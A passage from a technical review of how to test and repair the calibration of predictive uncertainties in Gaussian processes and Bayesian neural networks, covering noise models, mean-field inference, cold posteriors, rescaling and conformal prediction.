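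Their choice of five degrees of freedom has little support. They tried 2, 5, 7, 10 and 15, and the CRPS was 4.54 with two degrees of freedom and 0.14 with all the others. A Student-t with two degrees of freedom has infinite variance, and the formula that matches its variance to the outputs multiplies the standard deviation by √((v − 2)/v), which is zero at v = 2. The fitted distribution was therefore about 0.00001 wide, and heavy tails did not cause its poor score. The scores from 5 to 15 were practically equal, so this experiment cannot distinguish a heavy-tailed D from a nearly normal one.

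On two real datasets, a power plant's output and Germany's electricity demand, the Student-t model had the best CRPS in 17 of 18 comparisons. But plots of predicted against observed percentiles looked much the same for all three noise models, and the Student-t intervals were narrower in an example forecast. The better scores therefore came from more accurate and sharper predictions, with little change in calibration. A validator shouldn't take a better CRPS as evidence that the errors follow a Student-t distribution, and still has to check the PIT values.

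### Networks that learn the noise variance

Many regression networks have two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and train both by minimising the negative log-likelihood. Leaving out a constant, the loss for an observation y is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

This lets the noise vary between inputs, but the formula also creates two problems in training.

An observation pulls on the mean with strength (y − μ)/σ². For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so once σ² has adjusted to errors of size r, the pull is r/r² = 1/r. Errors of 10 then give a pull of 0.1, while errors of 0.1 give a pull of 10. Training therefore concentrates on the region that the network already fits well, and may fit a learnable pattern in the other region as noise. The resulting u can still be calibrated, because it matches the size of the errors, but it is much larger than necessary.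 Calibration checks will not detect this, but comparing u with that of another model will.

Overfitting instead makes u too small. If the mean passes close to the training points, the model can keep lowering the loss by shrinking σ² to match the errors. If the errors on the training data are half as large as those on new data, the learned noise standard deviation is about half its correct size and the held-out ZMS is about 4. Averaging over the weights restores some of the missing variance, and stopping the training early limits the overfitting, but neither guarantees the right value.

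### Five networks that estimate the masses of galaxy clusters

Few applied papers report the shape of their z-score distribution. *A deep learning approach to member identification and mass estimation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for five networks that estimate the mass of a galaxy cluster from the positions and speeds of its galaxies. The clusters are simulated, so their true masses are known. The main difficulty is interlopers, galaxies that appear to be in the cluster but lie in front of or behind it.

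The networks differ in their inputs. Each has a distribution over weights only in its final layers, which output the mean and the noise standard deviation. Wang and colleagues approximated this distribution by mean-field variational inference and used 1,000 draws per prediction. The table gives the z-scores for 13,569 simulated views of 4,523 clusters.

| Input to the network | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis | Within 1u | Beyond 3u |
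|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True members only | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| All galaxies | −0.04 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 4.7 | 61.6% | 2.4% |
| All galaxies, weighted by probability of membership | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 6.6 | 76.2% | 0.6% |
| The same, with probabilities that ignore brightness | 0.10 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 5.1 | 62.9% | 2.3% |
| All galaxies, with brightness as an extra input | −0.27 | 1.78 | 0.42 | 7.0 | 46.2% | 8.1% |
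| *Normal D with a correct u* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 68.3% | 0.27% |

None of the five matches a normal D. Four networks are overconfident, with errors 24% to 78% larger than stated, and the weighted network is slightly underconfident.

The network that uses true members only is miscalibrated mostly in scale. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the table would put 52% of its z-scores within ±1 and 3.4% beyond ±3, close to the observed 54.6% and 4.0%. For the weighted network, the same calculation gives 72% and 0.1%, against an observed 76.2% and 0.6%. Its scale is nearly right, but its z-scores have tails that are too heavy, like those of the Gaussian processes for diffusion energies.

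Wang and colleagues computed intervals by replacing each network's mixture with a single normal, and they suggest that this approximation does not fully describe the predictive uncertainty. The errors do not fit the mixture itself either. In their networks, the mean is a linear function of normally distributed weights, which are independent of the weights that set the noise, so the mixture must be symmetric and cannot produce a skewness of 0.84. A kurtosis of 6.6 would require the standard deviation of the predicted variance across draws to exceed its mean, which is implausible after training on more than 17,000 examples.

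Two features of the training data may contribute. Wang and colleagues made all masses about equally common in training, but light clusters dominate the test set. They also included in the training set views of the rarest, heaviest clusters from up to about 195 directions each. These views are not independent, so training errors on them may be smaller than errors on new clusters.

Adding brightness as an extra input reduced the scatter of the errors by 9.4% compared with the network that used all galaxies, but it made the uncertainties less well calibrated, raising the standard deviation of the z-scores from 1.24 to 1.78.

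The weighted network's uncertainties are also of little use for inputs unlike its training data. When Wang and colleagues centred each cluster on its brightest galaxy instead of its true centre, the median predicted mass fell by 47.6% in the third of clusters with the largest offsets between the two. This is a shift of 0.28 on the logarithmic scale that the network predicts, about twice the network's typical u of 0.13.

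### Mean-field inference can make u too large

Mean-field variational inference, which Wang and colleagues and Hsia and colleagues both used, treats the weights as independent. Textbooks usually warn that it makes uncertainties too small. This is correct for the weights, but Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that it can make the uncertainties of predictions too large.

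They prove their results for linear regression, where the exact posterior has a formula. Consider a model with two weights, y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise, with a noise variance of 1 and independent standard normal priors. Suppose all 100 training inputs are (0.71, 0.71), a point at distance 1 from the origin. These data determine the sum of the weights well and contain no information about their difference. The inverse of the exact posterior covariance matrix is

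| | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 51 | 50 |
| θ₂ | 50 | 51 |

The best mean-field approximation keeps the correct means but uses only the diagonal of this matrix, so each weight gets a variance of 1/51. At the training input, the exact variance of the function is 1/101 (about 0.0099) and the mean-field variance is 1/51 (about 0.0196), roughly twice as large. At the perpendicular input (0.71, −0.71), about which the data contain no information, the exact variance is the prior variance of 1. The mean-field variance there is also 1/51, which is 51 times too small.

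The problem at the training input gets worse as the number of weights grows. The table shows the calculation repeated with the same 100 observations, again at a single input at distance 1 from the origin whose coordinates are all equal.

| Number of weights | Exact variance at the training input | Mean-field variance there | Exact variance at a perpendicular input | Mean-field variance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
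| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 32 | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |

With 1,024 weights, the 100 observations barely reduce the mean-field variance below its prior value of 1. After adding the noise variance, u² at the training input is 1.91 instead of 1.01, so the expected ZMS is 0.53 even though the noise model and the prior are exactly right.

Odgers and colleagues prove two general versions of this. First, if the prior gives all weights the same variance, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact one. Second, the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal axes of the exact posterior average exactly 1, so a variance that is too small along some axes must be too large along others. Held-out points usually resemble the training data, so a validator is more likely to see variances that are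 too large than ones that are too small, which appear when someone uses the model on unfamiliar inputs.

The proofs do not cover neural networks, but Odgers and colleagues trained two small ones on a sine wave, one with 16 units per hidden layer and one with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much wider intervals around the observed points.

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to 500 noisy observations of a wavy curve. At 1,000 and 2,000 units, the predictions of mean-field networks with a sigmoid activation, an S-shaped function applied at each unit, reverted to the prior as if there were no data. This did not happen to networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Sheinkman and Wade attribute the sigmoid networks'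 failure to a known theorem about very wide mean-field networks that applies to the sigmoid but not to the ReLU.

They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate sampling method that takes a lot of computation. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the mean-field approximation at every width and with both activations, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow, and narrower than the mean-field ones. They suspect that the sampler did not explore the posterior fully. The noise prior may also be responsible. They added noise with a parameter of 0.25, but the half-normal prior on the noise has a parameter of 0.001. A prior that favours such small noise forces the model to treat some of the scatter as part of the curve, so even exact inference would give intervals that are too narrow.

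With 20 units per layer and one to six layers, mean-field ReLU networks generally had better accuracy and coverage as they got deeper, while networks fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not. When Sheinkman and Wade trained on the middle of the curve and tested on its ends, the intervals from wide networks fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo contained almost none of the true values.

### The cold posterior effect

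Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that making the posterior artificially narrower often improves predictions, though it should make them worse if the model is correct and its posterior accurate. They narrowed the posterior by setting its temperature T below 1, and called the improvement the cold posterior effect. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as including every observation ten times and sharpening the prior to match.

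An image classifier with 20 layers had clearly better accuracy and log-likelihood at temperatures below 0.1 than at T = 1, and the advantage persisted down to 0.0001. A network that labels film reviews as positive or negative did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used a temperature below 1, in at least one case because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that worked well without one.

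Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached a different conclusion with a more accurate sampler. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, using 512 specialised processors, and a single draw could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. Independent runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for images and 98% for film reviews, although some individual weights differed. The networks performed close to their best at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image.

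### Noise model, prior or inference

Wenzel and colleagues named three possible causes, and each has since found supporters. The first is the noise model, or likelihood. With augmentation, the usual likelihood no longer describes how the data arose. Curation causes a similar mismatch. If the people who assemble a dataset discard ambiguous images, the remaining labels are more certain than the likelihood implies, and a lower temperature gives each label more weight. But the likelihood cannot be the whole explanation, since Cheng and colleagues and *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) both cite work in which the effect persisted after researchers had properly built augmentation into it.

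This kind of mismatch is easier to handle in regression. Raising a normal density with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives a normal density with variance Tσ², up to a constant factor. Sharpening the likelihood is therefore the same as assuming less noise when fitting the weights, and a network that learns its noise variance can make this adjustment during training.

The prior is another candidate, since most networks use independent normal priors for convenience. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work in which heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the effect, when the researchers used a sampling method. They tested whether this carries over to cheaper methods, with the following design:

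- three image classification datasets, without augmentation
- four priors (normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t)
- seven inference methods, of which two were mean-field, one was linearised Laplace and four were particle methods
- a wide range of temperatures at and below 1, with three random seeds for each setting

Changing the inference method had a large effect on the measures, while changing the prior had little effect on any of them. The mean-field methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect and the worst results even at their best temperatures. The linearised Laplace method had a good log-likelihood but a much worse calibration error. Cheng and colleagues call its cold posterior effect pronounced in one place and mixed in another. The particle methods were the most stable across temperatures and often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues tuned each method for validation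 accuracy, which may have favoured accurate settings over well-calibrated ones. They tested only simple priors with fixed hyperparameters.

These results point to inference as a major cause, and the linear example shows how. With 1,024 weights, a temperature of 0.011 reduces the mean-field variance at the training input from 0.91 to the exact value, 0.0099. Cooling therefore improves the prediction there even though the noise model and the prior are both correct. But at perpendicular inputs, where the exact variance is 1, the same temperature also reduces the variance to 0.0099, which makes predictions on unfamiliar inputs far too confident. In experiments on standard regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that the temperature closest to exact inference was below 1 for held-out points that resembled the training data, and higher, often above 1, for unusual ones.

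A validator can use simulated data to distinguish these causes. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from the prior, generated data from them and ran two sampling methods on the data. Both methods performed best at T = 1. The model is correct for such data, as in simulation-based calibration, so if an inference method still does better at a lower temperature, the method is at fault. If it does best at T = 1 on simulated data but at a lower temperature on the real data, the problem is more likely the noise model or the prior.

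Most of this evidence comes from classifying images, with some from text. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* notes that researchers usually discuss the effect for classification and have had difficulty identifying the conditions that produce it. In regression, cooling may change calibration only slightly, because it reduces only the weights' share of u². If the noise variance is 1 and the weights add 0.01, lowering the temperature to zero reduces u by only 0.5%.

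For a regression network, the distribution at T = 1 can be trusted only as far as the inference is accurate and the noise model fits. In mean-field networks, u is likely to be too large near the training data, particularly if the network is wide. Anyone who uses validation data to choose a lower temperature needs new data to test the result.

### Sampling methods and ensembles on regression data

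In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) directly compare Bayesian neural networks with a deep ensemble on six standard regression datasets. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units and output a mean and a noise scale. The baseline was a deep ensemble of 12 trained networks. They then started a Markov chain from each trained network, using either the No-U-Turn sampler, a common form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or their own faster microcanonical sampler.

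They measured coverage at nominal levels of 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%, and defined the calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between actual and nominal coverage. Even a perfect model would show some calibration error by chance, with a root-mean-square value of about 0.38/√M for M independent test points. The table includes this value for comparison.

| Dataset | Test points | Expected by chance | Deep ensemble | No-U-Turn sampler | Microcanonical sampler |
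|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 62 | 0.048 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |
| Energy | 154 | 0.031 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Concrete | 206 | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Airfoil | 301 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 3,476 | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Protein | 9,146 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |

Only one of the samplers' 12 calibration errors, the No-U-Turn sampler's on the energy data, is as small as chance would produce. On the two largest datasets, the samplers' errors are more than ten times the chance level. Such errors would be hard to detect in a small test set, so the smaller datasets can't show whether the samplers have errors that large.

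Sampling clearly reduced the calibration error on the yacht, energy and bike sharing data but made little or no difference on the other three datasets. Yet both samplers had a better average log predictive density than the ensemble on all six. On the airfoil data, the microcanonical sampler raised the log predictive density from 0.02 to 0.61, while the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.086. The gain came largely from accuracy, since the root-mean-square error fell by a third. Comparing only log predictive density would therefore greatly overstate how much the uncertainties improved.

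The ensemble was overconfident on the protein data and underconfident on the bike sharing data, so an ensemble's calibration on one dataset does not reliably predict its calibration on another. Both samplers tended to be slightly underconfident.

The remaining errors could come from the inference or from the model. Sommer and colleagues started their chains at trained networks, ran them for a fixed, fairly short time, and left out the step that would correct for the sampler's finite step size. Their convergence measure stayed well above the usual cutoffs. But the two samplers had almost the same calibration errors on the bike sharing data (0.080 and 0.081) and the protein data (0.056 and 0.057). Two different algorithms would be unlikely to agree so closely if their own approximation errors were responsible. The errors may instead come from something the samplers share, such as the normal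 noise model or the trained networks they started from.

Izmailov and colleagues compared accurate sampling by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with methods that need less computation. For classifiers, they found that deep ensembles gave predictions closer to the sampled ones than standard variational inference did. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that particle methods did better than mean-field methods. An ensemble is therefore a more sensible starting point than a mean-field approximation for an ordinary regression network, although the ensemble's prescribed distribution can still be badly wrong.

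### What better sampling can fix

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is now practical and should become the main approach to Bayesian deep learning. They say that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the initial training. On the airfoil data, a single chain with 1,000 draws matched the log predictive density of an ensemble of 35 networks. They also cite results for larger models. On an image classifier with 73 million parameters, sampling gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.31 and a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.56 and 0.014 for a method that averages weights from the end of training. Adapting a language model by sampling some of its weights made it much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but slightly worsened its loss on English text.

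There is convincing evidence that training takes a manageable amount of compute for networks of moderate size. Prediction still takes a lot, because every stored draw needs its own pass through the network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as much compute as prediction with a single network. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged on a large network, and they describe sampling as approximate too.

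Better inference brings a Bayesian neural network's predictions closer to the distribution that its noise model and prior imply, but calibration also depends on whether that distribution matches the data. If the real noise has heavy tails and the network's noise model is normal, the shape of D will be wrong even with a perfect sampler.

More accurate inference can make the calibration worse if a crude method's errors happened to offset the model's. This may have happened in Sheinkman and Wade's experiment, where mean-field ReLU networks had better coverage than the same networks under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which should be closer to the exact posterior. The noise prior favoured values that were much too small, which would make the exact intervals too narrow, while the mean-field approximation tends to widen intervals near the data. Switching to the better sampler would have made the uncertainties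 worse unless the noise prior was also corrected.

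## What to do when the test fails

When held-out errors don't follow the distribution the model specifies, the user can change the model, rescale its uncertainties, fit a new shape to its z-scores, or use conformal prediction, which sets intervals by ranking held-out errors. The later options in this list keep less of the model's original error distribution, so they support weaker claims.

### Change the model

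A new kernel or noise model gives a new predictive distribution from the training data alone, so D is again prescribed. If it passes on fresh data, the user can make the same claims as if the first model had passed. This is also the only option that can improve the predicted mean, because the others leave it unchanged. The kind of failure suggests what to change. For example, large errors in the contrasts between neighbouring points suggest a rougher kernel, and scattered outliers suggest Student-t noise.

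The new test needs new data because a search over models will eventually find one that passes by luck. Suppose a user tries five wrong kernels on the same test set, and the test has an 80% chance of rejecting each one. If the results were independent, at least one kernel would pass with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Results on the same data are usually correlated, which lowers this probability, but not below 20%. It is better to compare candidates by their likelihood or leave-one-out errors on the training data, and to test only the winner on held-out data.

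### Rescale the uncertainties

The simplest repair is to multiply every u by the same factor s. This divides the ZMS by s², so setting s = √ZMS on held-out data makes the ZMS exactly 1 on those data and about 1 on new data of the same kind. For example, a ZMS of 1.44 gives s = 1.2.

The scaling factor s doesn't change the shape of the z-score distribution or the ranking of the uncertainties. In the earlier example, where the function is flat for 90% of the test points and steep for the rest, the ZMS was already 1, so s = 1 and scaling has no effect.

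After rescaling, the model no longer prescribes a normal distribution, because the scale factor s came from held-out errors and not from the model and its training data. A rescaled Gaussian process is still a Gaussian process, so a normal D remains a coherent hypothesis to test. For a Bayesian neural network, generally no prior and noise model would produce the rescaled distribution, so treating ±1.96 × s × u as a 95% interval is the user's own assumption.

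Caterino, Demianski and colleagues (2026) give a careful example in *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks*. Gamma-ray bursts are flashes of high-energy radiation visible from very far away. To estimate their distances, the team first trained a network to predict the distances of supernovae from their redshifts. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. It approximates the posterior by switching off units at random in each of 1,000 runs, and the spread over those runs adds to u. The team used 70% of the supernova data for training, 15% to fit a single scale factor and 15% to test the result.

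Recalibration reduced the miscalibration area on the test data from 0.09 to 0.02 and the average predicted variance from 0.264 to 0.126 (averages over five trainings), so the predictions became both better calibrated and sharper. The network had been underconfident, and the variances imply that recalibration multiplied its standard deviations by about √(0.126/0.264) = 0.69.

This test set cannot distinguish an area of 0.02 from perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected area of about 0.31/√M on M independent points, which is about 0.02 here because the test set had at most about 255 of the catalogue's 1,701 observations. The quantile plot still showed mild departures from the normal in the tails, which a single scaling factor cannot remove. The rescaled u is also untested for very near and very distant supernovae, because Caterino and colleagues excluded redshifts below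 0.02 from the calibration and test sets and kept the three supernovae beyond redshift 1.7 for training. They use the network only up to redshift 1.5.

The way you choose the factor s matters if D isn't normal. Suppose u is correct and the errors divided by u follow a unit-variance Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Half of the errors then lie within 0.59u of zero, compared with 0.67u for a normal distribution. A user who picks s so that the normal 50% interval covers half of the points would get s = 0.87, which raises the ZMS from 1 to 1.32. Choosing s to make the ZMS 1 instead would keep u a standard deviation.

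The factor is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 4% when it is estimated from 255 independent normal errors. The ZMS of a test set of the same size then varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.125, compared with 0.089 if the factor were known exactly, so the test has to allow for the extra scatter.

### A factor that varies between inputs

Rivera corrects the variance of a Gaussian process separately at each input, and then adjusts the tails. The correction has five steps:

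1. Split the data into five parts, predict each part from the other four with refitted hyperparameters, and repeat for 20 random splits.
2. At each training input, average the squared errors and subtract the noise variance. This estimates the squared error for the function itself.
3. Divide by the average variance that the model reported for the same predictions. This is the calibration ratio, and a ratio of 2 means that the actual squared error is twice the reported one.
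4. Limit each ratio to the range from 0.5 to 4, and average the logarithms of the ratios around the new input, giving nearby inputs more weight. Logarithms make ratios of 2 and ½ cancel.
5. Multiply the reported variance at the new input by the result.

Step 2 estimates the noise variance from differences between neighbouring observations, because a kernel that is too smooth inflates the fitted noise variance.

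To correct the tails, Rivera pools the held-out z-scores and computes their kurtosis κ. If κ is above 3, Rivera replaces the normal with a Student-t that has 4 + 6/(κ − 3) degrees of freedom. For example, a kurtosis of 6 gives six degrees of freedom, which raises the multiple of u for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.45.

The table shows results for 100 training points on a grid, with a squared-exponential kernel fitted in every case. It gives coverage as the range over three test inputs and width as the average at the centre.

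| True kernel | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (correct) | 94–95% | 99% | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Matérn-2.5 | 88–91% | 96–97% | 1.27 | 1.88 |
| Matérn-1.5 | 82–86% | 94–95% | 1.48 | 2.14 |
| Matérn-0.5 | 63–69% | 86–88% | 2.11 | 3.65 |

The correction works well for a moderate error in smoothness but does not fully repair a severe one. It also makes the intervals of a correct model 70% too wide. In the severe case, a bootstrap method that adds only the uncertainty about the hyperparameters reached 69% to 74%, so the correction still helps much more there.

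Rivera attributes the excess width to cross-validation, since a model trained on four fifths of the data makes larger errors. A bigger cause is probably that the method discards inputs where the estimate in step 2 is negative, which happens whenever the squared error is smaller than the noise variance. With the correct kernel and 100 points, the noise variance is 0.55 and the variance of the function is only about 0.06, so the method keeps only about the largest third of the squared errors. The ratio reaches its upper limit of 4 at roughly 70% of the remaining inputs, so the average ratio is about 3 even though the true ratio is 1. This would widen the intervals by about 75%, close to the 70% observed.

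The tail adjustment adds to the excess. A Student-t with six degrees of freedom has a variance of 1.5, and its multiple of 2.45 already includes that extra spread. For errors with a kurtosis of 6 whose variance is already right, the correct multiple is 2.00.

A user of this method can claim that its intervals adapt to location and are usually conservative when the kernel is nearly right. The t-quantile is an empirical adjustment and does not give a tested D.

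### Fitting a new shape to the z-scores

Pion and Vazquez keep the mean and u of a Gaussian process and replace its normal D by a generalised normal distribution, with density proportional to

exp(−(|z|/λ)^β)

The parameter λ sets the width of the distribution, and β sets how heavy its tails are. A β of 2 gives a normal distribution, and a β of 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has a kurtosis of 6. Smaller values of β give even heavier tails.

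They fit β and λ to the leave-one-out z-scores of the training points, with uniform priors between 0 and 10. With a few dozen points, many pairs of values fit almost equally well, so they draw a large sample of pairs from the posterior and choose one pair by either of two rules.

The variance rule sorts the sampled pairs by the variance of their distributions and takes the pair at the 1 − δ quantile. If the family contains the true distribution, δ = 0.1 gives a 90% posterior probability that the chosen distribution is at least as wide as the true one. A smaller δ gives wider intervals.

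The uniformity rule is meant to make the PIT values as uniform as possible. For each pair, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to every other sampled pair, since any of them might be the truth, and takes the 1 − δ quantile of these distances. It then picks the pair with the smallest quantile.

Pion and Vazquez tried both rules on standard test functions, using 20 noise-free training points per input dimension, 4,000 test points and 100 repetitions. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals, with δ = 0.1 for both rules. The last column is for a conformal method described below.

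| Function (number of inputs) | Gaussian process | Variance rule | Uniformity rule | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price (2) | 88% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Hartmann (3) | 95% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Ackley (4) | 93% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Dixon–Price (4) | 92% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 91% | 94% | 92% | 93% |

The fitted shapes help most where the Gaussian process is badly wrong in either direction. On the Hartmann function, the original 95% intervals had exactly the right coverage, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the PIT values was 0.16, and the uniformity rule reduced it to 0.09. On the Dixon–Price and Rosenbrock functions, where the distances were already 0.07 and 0.06, the rule did not reduce them. The variance rule is safer for 95% intervals because the uniformity rule often leaves them slightly too narrow.

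The reported interval widths are hard to interpret. On the Branin function, the variance rule's intervals were on average 1.91 times as wide as the Gaussian process's, yet they covered fewer points. This cannot happen in a single run, because both methods' intervals have the same centres and their widths differ by the same factor at every point. The average must therefore combine runs where the variance rule's intervals were narrower with a few where they were extremely wide.

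The fitted distribution is the same at every input, so it can be right on average over the region but wrong in parts of it. Pion and Vazquez give no guarantee for this method, which assumes that the leave-one-out z-scores resemble those at new inputs and that the generalised normal family is flexible enough. They developed it for noise-free data, and extending it to noisy data requires a noise model.

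### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on modelling D and uses the ranks of held-out errors. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for 95% intervals:

1. Train the model and fix it.
2. Compute |E|/u for each of m calibration points that played no part in training.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position k, which is 0.95 × (m + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
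4. At a new input, report the prediction ± q × u.

With 99 calibration points, k is 95. When the new point's score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) gives the general result that the coverage is at least the nominal level and exceeds it by at most 1/(m + 1).

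This guarantee holds for any model and any D, even if u is badly wrong. If every u is twice as large as it should be, q is half as large and the intervals stay the same. The guarantee requires only that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, as they are when all are independent draws from the same source.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new inputs. For a particular calibration set, the true coverage of the intervals is a fixed number that may differ from 95%. Across calibration sets, the standard deviation of this coverage is 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration points and 0.7 with 999.

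Coverage at individual inputs can be much further from the target. In the example of the flat and steep regions, the conformal q is about 1.84. The intervals then cover 99.6% of outcomes in the flat region and 53% in the steep one, which gives 95% overall. A single q cannot correct a u that is wrong by different amounts in different places.

The guarantee also fails if the inputs change after calibration. If the user later works mostly in the steep region, coverage falls towards 53%. Rivera points out that exchangeability also fails when a user chooses the training inputs by design and predicts at fixed locations, as is standard in geostatistics and computer experiments.

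At the 95% level, the method returns an infinite interval when there are too few calibration points to estimate where the largest 5% of errors begin. With 18 points, for example, k is 19 but there are only 18 scores. A finite interval requires m to be at least 19 at this level and at least 99 at the 99% level.

### Conformal methods for interatomic potentials and Bayesian networks

Ho and colleagues study interatomic potentials, models that predict the forces on atoms in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They object to a single q because the quality of u varies with an atom's surroundings. One remedy is to sort atomic environments into classes and calibrate each separately, which guarantees coverage within every class. In the flat and steep example, the steep region would get its own q of about 4.96. However, each class needs enough calibration points, and Ho and colleagues found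 only a modest gain over a single q.

A small neural network can make q, the factor that multiplies the uncertainty u, vary smoothly by predicting it from a description of the atom's surroundings. The network is trained to bring the rescaled uncertainty close to the size of the actual error, with more weight on large errors. On a general-purpose potential called MACE-MP-0, this improved the correlation between uncertainty and error by an order of magnitude, but the method no longer has a coverage guarantee.

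The rescaled uncertainty may also no longer be a standard deviation. A model that minimises the absolute difference between its prediction and |E| learns the median of |E|, which for normal errors is 0.67 standard deviations. A perfect fit would then have a ZMS of 2.2. A ZMS of 1 is therefore not the right target for such a method, although the extra weight on large errors changes the exact value.

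*SCOPE Before You Sample* (Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the full predictive distribution of a Bayesian neural network. The score is the negative log-likelihood of each observation. The prediction region contains every value whose density is above a threshold, so it can have separate pieces if the distribution has several peaks. In a simulation with two-peaked data, the regions differed from the ideal ones by a total length of 0.83 on average, against 3.01 for a conformal method that returns a single interval. Both methods had coverage close to the 90% target. Conformal prediction corrects the coverage, but the quality of the region still depends on the model.

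Using one density threshold for all inputs can give different coverage at different inputs, even when the model is exactly right. Suppose the errors are normal, and u is 1 at half of the inputs and 2 at the others. Densities are lower where u is larger, so a smaller share of values there passes the threshold. A threshold with 90% coverage overall covers 94% at the inputs with u = 1 and 86% at those with u = 2. The score |E|/u would give 90% at both, so it is the better choice for a user who needs reliable intervals at noisy inputs.

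### A whole distribution from ranks

Split conformal prediction gives an interval at one chosen level. Pion and Vazquez adapt conformal predictive systems to Gaussian processes, which gives a full predictive distribution without holding out any data. For a new input, the user picks a candidate value, adds it to the training data as if it were an observation, and computes the leave-one-out z-score of every point. The share of points whose z-score is below the candidate's is the predictive cumulative probability at that value.

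Pion and Vazquez show that this doesn't have to be repeated for every possible value. The difference between the candidate's z-score and a training point's z-score increases linearly with the candidate value, so the candidate overtakes each training point at exactly one threshold, which can be calculated with a formula. The n sorted thresholds form a step function that rises by 1/(n + 1) at each threshold, and a random number between 0 and 1 determines how the remaining 1/(n + 1) of probability is assigned.

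PIT values from this distribution are exactly uniform on average over datasets and new inputs. As with split conformal prediction, this doesn't guarantee calibration for a particular dataset. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% point, so it needs more data than the symmetric interval above to be finite. It is always finite with 39 or more training points and practically always infinite with 19 or fewer. With 30 points, it is infinite for 45% of draws of the random number.

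The guarantee also requires fixed hyperparameters. Users normally estimate them from the same data, which breaks exchangeability because the estimate uses the training points but not the new point. On the six-input version of the Hartmann function, reusing the data made coverage noticeably worse when there were few points, but the effect nearly vanished beyond about 120 points. Splitting the data restores the guarantee but makes the predictions worse. With 120 points, using half for the hyperparameters and half for prediction raised the root-mean-square error from 0.22 to 0.48, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stayed at 0.08. Pion and Vazquez therefore reused the data in their main comparison, so the conformal results in the table above are approximately calibrated but have no formal guarantee.

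### Circular validation

Every repair except changing the model uses held-out errors to adjust the uncertainties, so those errors can't be used to test whether the adjustment worked. Multiplying the uncertainties by √ZMS makes the ZMS exactly 1 on the data used to calculate it, even if the model is useless. Likewise, a conformal q calculated from 99 points covers 95 of them, whatever the model.

The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold of 1.36/√M assumes that the reference distribution D was fixed in advance. If D is a normal whose mean and variance were estimated from the same M z-scores being tested, it fits them more closely than the true distribution would, and the correct threshold drops to about 0.89/√M. A validator who keeps the usual threshold will almost never reject a correct shape, but will also miss many wrong ones.

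The solution is to split the data into a training set, a calibration set for the factor, shape or q, and a test set that the user examines once, as Caterino and colleagues did. Moslemi and colleagues tested the effect of reusing data. Their default method uses the same held-out set to guide the inference and set the threshold, which loses the exact coverage guarantee, while another version preserves the guarantee by setting the threshold on fresh data. At a target of 90%, coverage over eight benchmarks was 89.7% to 91.8% with reuse and 89.3% to 91.1% with fresh data. Reuse did little harm there, but their theoretical bound on the possible loss of coverage can be too loose to be useful at these sample sizes.

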